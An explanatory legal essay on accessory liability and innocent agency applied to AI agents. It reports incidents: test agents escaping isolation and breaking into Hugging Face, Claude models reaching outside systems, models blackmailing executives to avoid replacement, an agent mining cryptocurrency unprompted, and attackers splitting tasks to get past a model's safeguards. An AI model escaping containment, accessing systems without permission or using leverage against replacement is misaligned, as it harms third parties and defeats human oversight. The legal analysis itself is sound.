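# Accessory Liability When the Direct Actor Cannot Commit a Wrong

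## Why blaming a helper usually requires a wrongdoer

Accessory liability is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else to commit a wrong. A lookout can be guilty of a burglary without entering the house, and the person who supplied the gun can be guilty of murder. Employers and companies often have to pay for wrongs committed by their people. All of these rules assume that the direct actor, meaning the person or thing whose conduct immediately causes the harm, has committed a wrong. The assumption fails if the direct actor is a small child, a messenger who doesn't know that the parcel contains a bomb, or an AI system. The AI case is no longer hypothetical. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had escaped a controlled test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct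 human instruction.

### Crimes, torts and accessories

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. A tort is a wrong against a private person, who sues the wrongdoer, usually for money. The same punch can be both a crime and a tort. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing in tort need only show that their version is more likely than not to be true.

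Most crimes require both conduct and a mental element. The conduct (*actus reus*) is what the offender did or failed to do, along with any result the offence requires, such as a death. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the intention, knowledge or recklessness the offence requires. Recklessness means, roughly, seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it. A witness who gives false evidence in good faith does not commit perjury, because perjury requires that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it. A few offences require no such awareness. In England, for example, a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if someone else spiked the drink.

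The principal offender is the person whose own conduct makes up the crime, and an accessory is someone who helps or encourages it. Under an English statute of 1861, a court tries and punishes an accessory as if he were a principal, so it convicts a burglar's lookout of burglary rather than a lesser crime. The court can therefore convict the lookout only if there was a burglary. Liability that exists only because someone else committed a wrong is called derivative liability.

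The accessory must also have a guilty mind himself. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), the judge, Patrick Devlin, gave the example of a man who sells a gun to a murderer. Even if the seller wants only the money and doesn't care whether the victim lives, he can be an accessory if he knowingly supplies the weapon and intends to help. American law is generally more demanding. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that an American prosecutor must typically show that the helper acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. In 2014 the US government charged the delivery company FedEx over drugs it carried for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that officials had warned the company several times. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended the illegal sales. Prosecutors had more success against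 the managers of Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, under a statute with a similar intent requirement, because Backpage staff had edited the advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators.

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model looks much more like FedEx than like Backpage. Most of its customers do nothing illegal, and all of them get roughly the same service. Accessory liability is therefore hard to establish against the company even when a human criminal has used the model, and harder still when there is no human criminal.

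### The bus conductor who had nobody to abet

The standard illustration of derivative liability is an English case, *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940). A bus driver who could not see behind him relied on his conductor's signals to reverse. The conductor signalled carelessly, and the bus hit pedestrians. The magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving, since he had done what a careful driver would do, but convicted the conductor of aiding and abetting careless driving. The High Court quashed the conductor's conviction because there had been no careless driving for him to abet. The court also could not treat him as the principal offender, because he had not been driving.

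A New Zealand court soon followed the decision, on facts that make the rule look even stranger. *Some Recent Criminal Appeals* (1941), an article in the *New Zealand Law Journal*, recounts *The King v Harrison*, in which a truck ran down a man riding a pony and drove on for more than half a mile. Harrison owned the truck and was sitting in it, drunk. The jury found that another man, Talbot, was driving. They convicted Talbot of negligent driving but acquitted him of failing to stop, failing to check whether the rider was hurt and failing to help him. They convicted Harrison of those three failures. The Court of Appeal overturned Harrison's convictions because the duties belonged to the driver and, on the jury's findings, the driver had not broken them. The Chief Justice relied on *Thornton v Mitchell* and an earlier English case for the principle that a person "cannot aid another in doing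 something which that other has not done". Another judge thought that Harrison should have been acquitted even if Talbot had been guilty, since sitting next to a driver does not count as helping him without some act or words.

An English court can convict an accessory even if the police never caught the principal or an earlier jury acquitted him. Courts once required the principal to be convicted and sentenced first, but they abandoned that rule long ago. The prosecution must still prove that the offence took place. In *Thornton v Mitchell* it could not, because the more the conductor's own signal explained the accident, the less the driver had done wrong.

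In 1993, English law reformers proposed abolishing this rule. They argued that a helper's fault is complete once he has given the help, whatever the other person does next. They later changed their minds, partly because a person who sets up a murder seems to deserve a conviction for murder rather than for a lesser crime of encouragement. Parliament kept derivative liability but added new offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007. vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* notes that a person can commit these by encouraging or assisting a crime that never happens. The new offences may not help much with AI, because the helper's act must still be capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, and if the only actor is software, it is not obvious whose offence that would be.

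### Why an AI system cannot be the wrongdoer

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, which includes human beings and companies but not AI systems. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, concludes from this that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so any liability must fall on a human or a company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, set out the English position on private claims in a legal statement of July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that AI can neither owe duties nor incur liability. An AI system therefore cannot breach a duty. Where an offence requires knowledge, the Law Commission asks whether the person using the system had that knowledge.

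Legislatures could change this by giving software some form of legal personality, as they did with companies, and choosing which rights and obligations came with it. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Commission's view that current systems do not clearly warrant this step, though the Commission expects the idea to come up more often as the technology advances.

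A court can decide who is liable without settling whether AI models have goals or intentions in some other sense. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which an AI developer gave 16 models access to email inside a fictional company, then told them that they would be replaced or that the company's aims had changed. Some of the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even after express instructions not to. Researchers call some behaviour of this kind "scheming". The Commission doubts that models understand their tasks as people do, though others would disagree.

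A nine-year-old who picks up a loaded gun intending to hurt someone commits no crime in England, because criminal responsibility starts at ten. Yet courts convict companies, which have no brains, of crimes that require knowledge. So a mind is neither enough to make an offender nor, strictly, necessary. Proof that a model intended to blackmail someone would be important for many reasons, but it would not by itself give a prosecutor a defendant.

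### Two meanings of "agent"

Engineers and lawyers use the word "agent" differently. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal. Asked to arrange a holiday, it might choose a destination, compare hotels and pay for the flights with little or no supervision. A legal agent, such as an estate agent, is a person authorised to act for someone else, called the principal. (This has nothing to do with the principal offender in a crime.) Legal agents can bind their principals to contracts and owe them duties, including loyalty. An AI agent that books a hotel is doing a job that a legal agent might do, but it owes nobody a duty of loyalty, so suing it for breaching one would be pointless.

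The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors to place legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. If a legislature did this, an AI agent could break a legal duty, and the older rules about helpers and employers might apply again. The same survey covers law professor Christina Lee's concern about the developers of these systems. A shopping agent might steer its user towards shops that share revenue with the developer, through settings that the user never sees. Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them.

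### One gap in criminal law and another in tort

In criminal law, the gap is that there is no offence to be an accessory to. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more business, and it sends them. No employee reads the messages. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly, but the system cannot commit the offence and no employee knew about the false statements. Like the conductor, an engineer who helped set up the system has nobody to abet. A prosecutor would have to show that the company itself, or some human in it, had the required knowledge or recklessness.

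In tort, the gap concerns employers. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, however well the employer chose and trained the driver. This vicarious liability is also derivative, because it depends on the employee having committed a tort. If software is driving instead, no employee has committed one. The Taskforce therefore concluded, as SCL reports it, that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does as such. An employer is still liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, because then a human has committed the tort.

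Neither gap always leaves victims of AI without a remedy. The Law Commission stresses that autonomy makes liability gaps possible, not inevitable. It also points out that plenty of harm involving only humans leaves no one liable. For example, a careful driver who has a sudden, unforeseeable stroke may injure someone and owe them nothing.

### Negligence, and who might be negligent

When someone accidentally harms a person they have no contract with, the ordinary claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where a duty of care is owed. According to the law firm Ashurst, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty and fell short of the standard it set, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote from the failure.

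These requirements all concern the defendant's own conduct, so none depends on a wrong by the direct actor. The pedestrians in *Thornton v Mitchell* could have sued the conductor over his careless signal even if the driver was blameless. Someone harmed by an AI system can likewise sue the people responsible for the system without showing that it did anything wrong.

Such people may include the developer who builds a model, the deployer who uses it in a service, and the user who gives it a task. A single company may do all three. Supply chains also include firms that provide training data, adapt a model or resell it, and the Law Commission warns that working out which of them owed the victim a duty will not always be straightforward.

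Its own test case is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers designed the robot to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody can explain what went wrong. Arguing that the accident was unforeseeable would probably be a weak defence, because English law treats even a very small risk as foreseeable. The makers need not have foreseen the exact mechanism, only that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might hurt the child somehow. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If that is right, the family recovers nothing in negligence. Causation may be another obstacle, and Ashurst suggests that it could be the hardest in practice. If no one knows why a system did what it did, the family will struggle to prove that more careful training or testing would have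 prevented the harm.

Criminal law can also reach people for their own conduct when the direct actor cannot commit a crime, though the bar is higher. Just Security discusses *People v Knoller*, a California case in which two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and the owner knew that she was not strong enough to hold the dogs, but she walked them unmuzzled anyway. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, among other charges. On appeal, the California Supreme Court held that the test for murder was whether she knew that her conduct endangered another person's life. This test did not require any wrongdoing by the dogs, but the owner had been warned repeatedly about these particular dogs. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that Ford's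 executives had known of the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company.

Where negligence and ordinary criminal fault run out, the law has other devices, some of them centuries old and some only proposals:

- Innocent agency treats a person who uses a blameless actor to commit a crime as having committed it.
- Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for another's wrong without any fault of its own.
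- A non-delegable duty leaves its holder liable even after giving the task to someone else.
- Corporate attribution decides whose acts and knowledge count as the company's own.
- Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product.
- Some statutes name in advance the company that must answer for a machine.
- Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent.

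## Crimes committed through an innocent person: R v Michael (1840)

Long before *Thornton v Mitchell*, courts had a partial solution for cases in which the direct actor had committed no wrong. The doctrine of innocent agency treats a person who commits a crime through an innocent person as the principal offender, so the prosecution does not need to prove that anyone else committed a wrong. The textbook example is *R v Michael*, a poisoning case that the Central Criminal Court in London heard in 1840.

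Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son George, who lived with a nurse called Sarah Stephens. According to Lexplug's *People v. Acosta*, a summary of the case under the wrong name, Michael gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum, a solution of opium. She told Stephens it was medicine and the baby should have a teaspoonful every night. Stephens thought the baby didn't need medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while Stephens was out, her own five-year-old son found it and gave George a large dose, which killed him.

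According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, Michael argued in her defence that the other child had caused the death. The argument had some force, since the woman she had chosen to give the poison never gave it, and the boy who did had no part in her plan. The jury still convicted her. The trial judge then asked a panel of senior judges whether she had "administered" poison, as the charge alleged, and they held that she had. Because the boy did not know what he was doing, the law treated him as her instrument. She still intended the baby to die, and she had put the poison where someone could give it to him.

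This reasoning contains two ideas, either of which makes Michael a murderer. The first is attribution, which counts the boy's act as hers. The second is causation, which holds that she did something in order to kill and it caused the death. Only attribution requires another person to act between her act and the death.

Stephens's ignorance mattered as much as her son's would have. If she had discovered what was in the bottle and given the dose anyway, she would have been the principal offender and Michael an accessory, because courts generally treat another adult's free and informed choice as breaking the chain of causation.

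### What the prosecution has to prove

Australia's federal criminal code includes the rule, which the Attorney-General's Department explains for practitioners in *11.3 Innocent agency*. The defendant must have the mental element for each physical part of the offence. He must also "procure" another person's conduct, which means intentionally bringing it about. Finally, that conduct, together with any of the defendant's own, must be conduct that would have been an offence if he had done all of it.

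Procuring an offence is more than helping someone commit it. In the guide's example, a passenger who buys drinks for a driver helps the driver to drive drunk, but one who secretly spikes the driver's drink procures the offence. A court can also treat two people's conduct as one offence. If a fraudster posts a false order to a shop and sends an unwitting friend to collect the goods, the fraudster's lie and the friend's collection together make up an offence committed by the fraudster.

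In *White v Ridley* (1978), the High Court of Australia considered what happens if the person behind the plan changes his mind. White had sent cannabis to Australia by air, using the airline as an unwitting carrier. He then tried to cancel the shipment, but the airline delivered it, and a majority upheld his conviction for importing the drug. One of the majority, Harry Gibbs, accepted that people can withdraw from a crime they have set in motion, but only if they act in time and do what they reasonably can to undo it. On this approach, a user who sets an AI agent to commit a crime and then changes their mind should cut off the agent's access, not merely send it a message.

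### Why nobody can commit bigamy by proxy

*The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) distinguishes result-crimes from conduct-crimes. Result-crimes, such as murder and criminal damage, consist of causing something, and the means hardly matter. Conduct-crimes consist of doing a particular act, such as driving, marrying or entering a building. Innocent agency fits result-crimes easily but often fails with conduct-crimes.

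Bigamy is an example of a crime that can't be committed through an innocent person. A married person commits it by going through a marriage ceremony with someone else. If a woman persuades a married man that his wife has died, and he remarries in good faith, he has a defence. The woman is at fault, but she can't be the principal offender because she hasn't married anyone. The conductor in *Thornton v Mitchell* couldn't be the principal offender either, because he wasn't driving.

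The same problem arises when a person uses an animal or a machine. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), a court held that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered the land himself. Alldridge uses the case to doubt whether a person commits burglary by sending in a trained monkey or a robot.

Courts have sometimes stretched the rule to avoid a bad result. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak got a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan believed that she did, so the Court of Appeal quashed his rape conviction, but it upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting. It added that Leak could have been charged as a principal acting through Cogan, even though under English law at the time a husband living with his wife could not be convicted of raping her by his own act.

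Innocent agency is a poor explanation for convicting Leak, though few people would want him to go free. As Alldridge points out, the charge would have had to allege that Leak himself had sex with his wife without her consent. That was untrue, and even if it had been true, it would not have been a crime at the time. The Australian code avoids this result by requiring that the conduct would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it. Under the same test, someone who forces a public official to abuse his office does not commit the official's offence, because the person using force holds no office.

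The Court of Appeal also gave a better reason. The wife had been raped, whatever Cogan believed, and Leak had procured the rape. *R v Millward* (1994) developed this approach. Millward told an employee to tow a trailer on a public road behind a tractor with a badly maintained hitch. The trailer came loose and killed someone in a passing car. A jury acquitted the employee, who hadn't known about the hitch, but convicted Millward of procuring the offence of causing death by reckless driving. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It distinguished *Thornton v Mitchell* on the ground that the bus driver had driven carefully, so the forbidden conduct never took place. Millward's employee had taken a dangerous vehicle onto the road and lacked only a guilty mind.

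### Alldridge's proposal to drop the doctrine

Alldridge thinks innocent agency exists mainly because of old restrictions on convicting accessories, including the long-abandoned rule that the principal had to be convicted first. Judges in the early poisoning cases therefore had to call the poisoner a principal or let her go.

He would replace the doctrine with two simpler rules. For result-crimes, ordinary causation is enough. Michael did an act intending to kill, and it caused a death. For conduct-crimes, the person behind the act can be an accessory if the direct actor did something the criminal law forbids, even if the direct actor has a personal excuse such as youth or a mistake. Liability would still be derivative, but it would depend on a wrongful act rather than a guilty person. Leak would be an accessory to rape, and Fagin, who sends small boys out to steal handkerchiefs in *Oliver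 Twist*, would be guilty of procuring thefts.

His main argument is legality, the principle that courts should punish people only for what they did and what the law forbids. Fagin did not take the handkerchiefs, so charging him with taking them is a fiction. Timing is also a problem. If Fagin is the thief, he ought to have a thief's intention when the handkerchief leaves the pocket, but he may be asleep at that moment. For an accessory, the relevant state of mind is the one he has when he gives the help or encouragement.

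This seems right for human agents, and *Millward* moved English law some way towards it, but it is less useful for software. Alldridge's causation rule would work well, since he applies it to someone who releases a poisonous snake to kill a victim, and an AI agent could take the snake's place. His rule for conduct-crimes would not work, because it requires somebody who has done what the law forbids, and criminal prohibitions apply to persons. If Millward's tractor had steered itself, there would have been no employee whose driving he could have procured.

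In 1989 the Law Commission for England and Wales published a draft criminal code that would have made a person a principal for procuring acts by "another" who was under ten, lacked the required fault or had a defence. The rule would have applied even if the definition of the crime implied that the offender must act personally. Alldridge noticed that "another" meant another person, so the rule did not cover animals. It would not have covered software either. Parliament never enacted the code.

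### An innocent "person" or simply an "act"

In the United States, section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a template many states have drawn on, covers a defendant who "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the criminal conduct. This does not cover software, which is not a person. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), covers anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he or another person had performed it directly. That wording does not require a human intermediary, so an AI agent's transfer of stolen money could plausibly be the "act".

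The words "or another" also help federal prosecutors with crimes that only certain people can commit. A private citizen who tricks a bank officer into making a false entry in the bank's books may be liable despite not being a bank officer. Australian law would not hold the citizen liable.

The American provisions differ less in practice than they appear to. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is also guilty of an offence committed by his own conduct, and using a machine is conduct. A man who kills with a remote-controlled bomb can therefore be convicted without a doctrine of innocent agency. If an AI agent is merely a more complicated tool, its user is legally the direct actor, and prosecutors do not need to show that he acted through another person.

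For result-crimes, the tool approach gives the same answer as innocent agency, and may even be easier for prosecutors. A nurse who learns the truth can break the chain of causation by making her own choice. A model's output is not a person's choice, however sophisticated the planning behind it, so it should not break the chain in that way. (A sufficiently bizarre sequence of events still might.)

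For conduct crimes, liability depends heavily on the verb that defines the offence. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get unauthorised access to data, which includes a hacker who uses an AI agent for that purpose. Offences of driving or entering are much harder to apply to someone who acts through software, and treating the software as a tool does not make its user the driver.

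German law reaches similar results through the doctrine of indirect perpetration. Section 25 of the Criminal Code punishes a person who commits an offence himself or "through another", and indirect perpetration is the second form. The indirect perpetrator must control what happens, for instance because he knows something that the direct actor does not. The "other" must be a human being, so someone who uses a machine ordinarily commits the offence himself. Some writers have nevertheless proposed indirect perpetration as a model for AI. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) examines their arguments, but it is mostly about the negligence of the person behind the machine.

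German law also has offences, such as perjury, that an offender can commit only in person. If a liar persuades a witness to swear in good faith to something false, the witness has not committed intentional perjury, and the liar has not testified. The legislature therefore created a separate offence of inducing false testimony. This is a cleaner solution than pretending that the liar took the oath, and legislatures could create similar offences for particular harms caused through AI.

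International criminal law has its own version of perpetration through another person. According to Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026), most scholars in that field treat AI as a tool and look for the human behind it. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. Unaware of this, the enemy's forces deploy the system and bomb civilians, as the specialist intended. The soldiers are innocent intermediaries like Stephens's son, and the software is an instrument, more like the bottle.

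### The user who wants a crime and the user who wants money

A user who deliberately uses an AI agent to harm someone is the easy case. Suppose he tells it to break into his former partner's email and send her threats until she pays him. He has the mental element, he has started the process, and the agent does what he wanted. It doesn't matter that he never chose the password-guessing method or the words of the threats, just as it didn't matter that Michael never chose for the poison to be left on a mantelpiece or given to the baby by a five-year-old.

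Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers posed as a cybersecurity firm testing defences and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Their pretence resembles Michael's lie about the medicine. But a prosecutor would not need to show that the attackers deceived the model, or that a model can be innocent, because the attackers intended the break-ins and used software to carry them out.

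Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, agrees that the deliberate user is guilty but suggests accessory liability or conspiracy for a user who merely orders the AI to act. That user should instead be the principal. An accessory needs a principal and a conspiracy needs at least two people who agree, so neither works if no other human is involved.

A harder case is one where the user intends one crime and the agent commits another. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985) to argue that the user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention. A man who uses an agent to steal from one account, knowing that it might empty others, is not automatically guilty of every theft. But if he told it to take whatever it could find, a jury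 could easily infer that he intended them all.

Innocent agency doesn't make a user liable for an AI agent's crime when the user wanted only money. In Krook's example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and is horrified when it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Michael intended the death that occurred, but this user didn't intend any crime, and wanting to get rich is no substitute for that intent. The tool approach also fails, because it can attribute the software's conduct to the user but can't supply the guilty mind.

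If the user reads the agent's logs, sees a pyramid scheme and leaves it running because it makes money, he is no longer innocent. English courts can also punish people for failing to deal with a danger they created by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson.

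### Could recklessness be enough?

Glanville Williams, a leading English criminal lawyer, confined innocent agency to intended crimes. Alldridge saw no reason for this limit and thought the rule should extend to reckless damage, for example. He criticised a New Zealand bill that would have required the defendant to intend the agent's act. In his view, the only question should be whether the defendant had the mental element for the crime.

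The Model Penal Code is close to his position, since it requires only the kind of culpability that the offence itself requires. The federal statute is narrower because of the word "willfully". Australian law is in between. The defendant must intentionally bring about the other person's conduct, but recklessness about the consequences is enough if that is all the offence requires.

Suppose a farmer has twice watched an AI agent fly a crop-spraying drone dangerously close to a neighbour's greenhouse. He lets it fly a third time, and the drone crashes through the greenhouse roof. Recklessness is enough for criminal damage in England, so the farmer may well be guilty, and the court can convict him by treating the drone as his tool. The same argument could apply to the Law Commission's example of misleading messages to investors, if an employee had seen the system send misleading messages before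 and let it continue.

This rule would rarely catch a user who asks an AI agent to make a profit. Theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive someone of property permanently, and carelessness about what the agent might do satisfies neither requirement. Even where recklessness is enough, the user must have been aware of the relevant risk. Krook reports that an agent Alibaba was training began mining cryptocurrency without being told to, and that another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. A user who had read about these incidents might know that agents sometimes misbehave, but that knowledge is probably too general to make him reckless about his agent running a pyramid scheme. The evidence of recklessness would be much stronger if he had seen his own agent invent investment returns the week before.

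War crimes are harder still because international tribunals have generally required a more demanding mental element than recklessness for most crimes. Coco imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school, in what looks like a clear case of recklessness.

### When the AI agent hires the innocent people

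Krook's main argument concerns an AI agent that uses people, the reverse of a person using software. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents advertise jobs to humans. One agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into jobs that look equally harmless. Without knowing they are helping with a bomb plot, one worker could buy fertiliser and another a backpack, while others rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets.

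Krook concludes that these workers are innocent agents, so responsibility should pass to whoever coordinated them. In *Michael* that was the mother, but here it is an AI system, which is not a legal person, so responsibility doesn't reach anyone who can be held liable.

But Krook's bomb plot begins with a user who deliberately got round the AI system's safeguards to carry out a terrorist attack, and that user is the principal offender. He used software to get other people to act for him, and this extra step no more removes his liability than Stephens's leaving the bottle on the mantelpiece removed Michael's. A human is responsible unless the AI agent commits the crime without any human wanting it, as in the pyramid scheme.

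The paper's headline numbers also make the gap look larger than it is. Krook considers four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker) in five scenarios. Of the twenty outcomes, one is clear liability, ten depend on matters such as knowledge or negligence, and nine are no liability. Five of those nine outcomes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. Another is for an anonymous user. If he intended the crime he is guilty, and the difficulty of finding him is a problem of enforcement rather than a gap in the law.

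The paper also contains two smaller mistakes about English law. Krook writes that Cogan was never charged, but the jury convicted him and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. The paper also treats people who only assist as immune if the planned crime never happens, which overlooks the Serious Crime Act 2007. Neither mistake damages the central argument.

The best reply to that argument is that the hired humans don't create the gap. If the profit-seeking agent had run the whole pyramid scheme online, its user would still have been innocent and the victims would have lost just as much. Hiring people lets the agent do more in the physical world, which is a good reason to worry about it, but it also brings in people who can notice what is going on. If the person hired to chair the weekly meetings realises what he is selling, or suspects it and deliberately avoids finding out, he can be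 guilty himself, whether or not anyone can establish what the AI agent had in mind.

This reply is weaker for short, isolated jobs. A courier who carries one parcel learns almost nothing, and an agent could hire a different courier for each parcel. Krook is right, at least, that there could then be a serious crime with a dozen human participants and no offender.

Krook proposes strict liability for both users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. This is at least arguable for users, who choose to run the agent and can usually switch it off. For workers it seems a bad idea, because it would punish the people who know least about the plan, much like prosecuting the airline in *White v Ridley*. Krook's milder suggestion, a duty to take reasonable care when accepting work from an AI agent, is more promising. Someone who delivers a Pepsi would not be at risk, but someone who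 agrees to receive a huge bank transfer for a stranger's software ought to ask where the money came from.

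## When no human intended the crime: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face (2026)

Krook's pyramid scheme is hypothetical, but a real case with the same legal structure occurred in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack. No prosecutor had brought charges by 13 October, when Mills (2026) reviewed the case in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, but California's attorney general had opened an inquiry into this and other incidents.

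### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent hundreds of real software vulnerabilities and asks it to turn each into a working attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally stop them from hacking and used versions that were less inclined to refuse. It relied instead on isolating the test environment, but the agents got out and onto the internet.

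Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with its safeguards on. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that it had trained this model to be highly persistent.

The agents were looking for the test's answers, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the server workers that deliver its datasets and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Paubox reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages.

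According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research group METR later counted more than 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board, about 700 of which carried out the attack. Accounts of the pace differ. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, while the law firm Ballard Spahr reports roughly 17,000 in under two days.

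Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff back to the hacking test, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made a public announcement the next day.

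### The warnings before 8 July

A company that had no reason to expect any of this would be in a much better legal position than one that had foreseen it, and OpenAI was somewhere between the two.

In early May, an agent that could not finish its task offline tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access. On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to an internal server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

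The server crashed under the load late on 4 July. Investigators then found how far the agents had got into it, took it offline and tightened the restrictions. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they later escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to each other meant. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its later investigation also found that agents doing unrelated work in May had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials.

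Several people each knew part of what had happened. None of them seems to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face, but by 7 July OpenAI's staff knew that agents in this test had taken over a system they had no permission to control. Lawyers disagree about whether the law combines what different employees know and attributes it to the company.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. It found that its Claude models had got into the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. According to the Ballard Spahr alert *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

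This looks like ordinary carelessness, even further from a deliberate crime than OpenAI's case. But two of the victims didn't know anything had happened until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued anyone before then. The law may not have required any company to tell them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that even the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

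### The federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986, is the main American law against hacking. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply here, and they differ in what the defendant must have intended.

| Provision | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed |
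| 1030(a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | Knowing transmission of a program, code or command | Intentional damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| 1030(a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None |

OpenAI could hardly argue that the access was authorised. As Mills notes, a federal appeals court held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public web pages is not usually unauthorised access, but these agents used other people's credentials and went into private systems. The fact that software did the hacking does not help OpenAI much either. If an AI agent is a tool, as the cases on innocent agency suggest, its conduct can count as its user's.

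OpenAI intended its agents to break into computers, but only into practice targets that it was entitled to attack. It did not intend the unauthorised access, and that lack of intention probably defeats the case under (a)(2), the simplest of the four offences.

The offence of sending harmful code doesn't require intentional access, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission and intend the damage. Although OpenAI knowingly started the agents, it did not know that they were sending commands to Hugging Face and did not intend those commands to damage anything.

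Cohen and colleagues argue that the third offence in the table is the best fit, because it covers recklessness. OpenAI took a very capable model, told it to exploit vulnerabilities, switched off the safeguards and left it with one restricted connection to the outside. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk. The accusation is more plausible in light of the events of May and June, which OpenAI had not yet described when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August.

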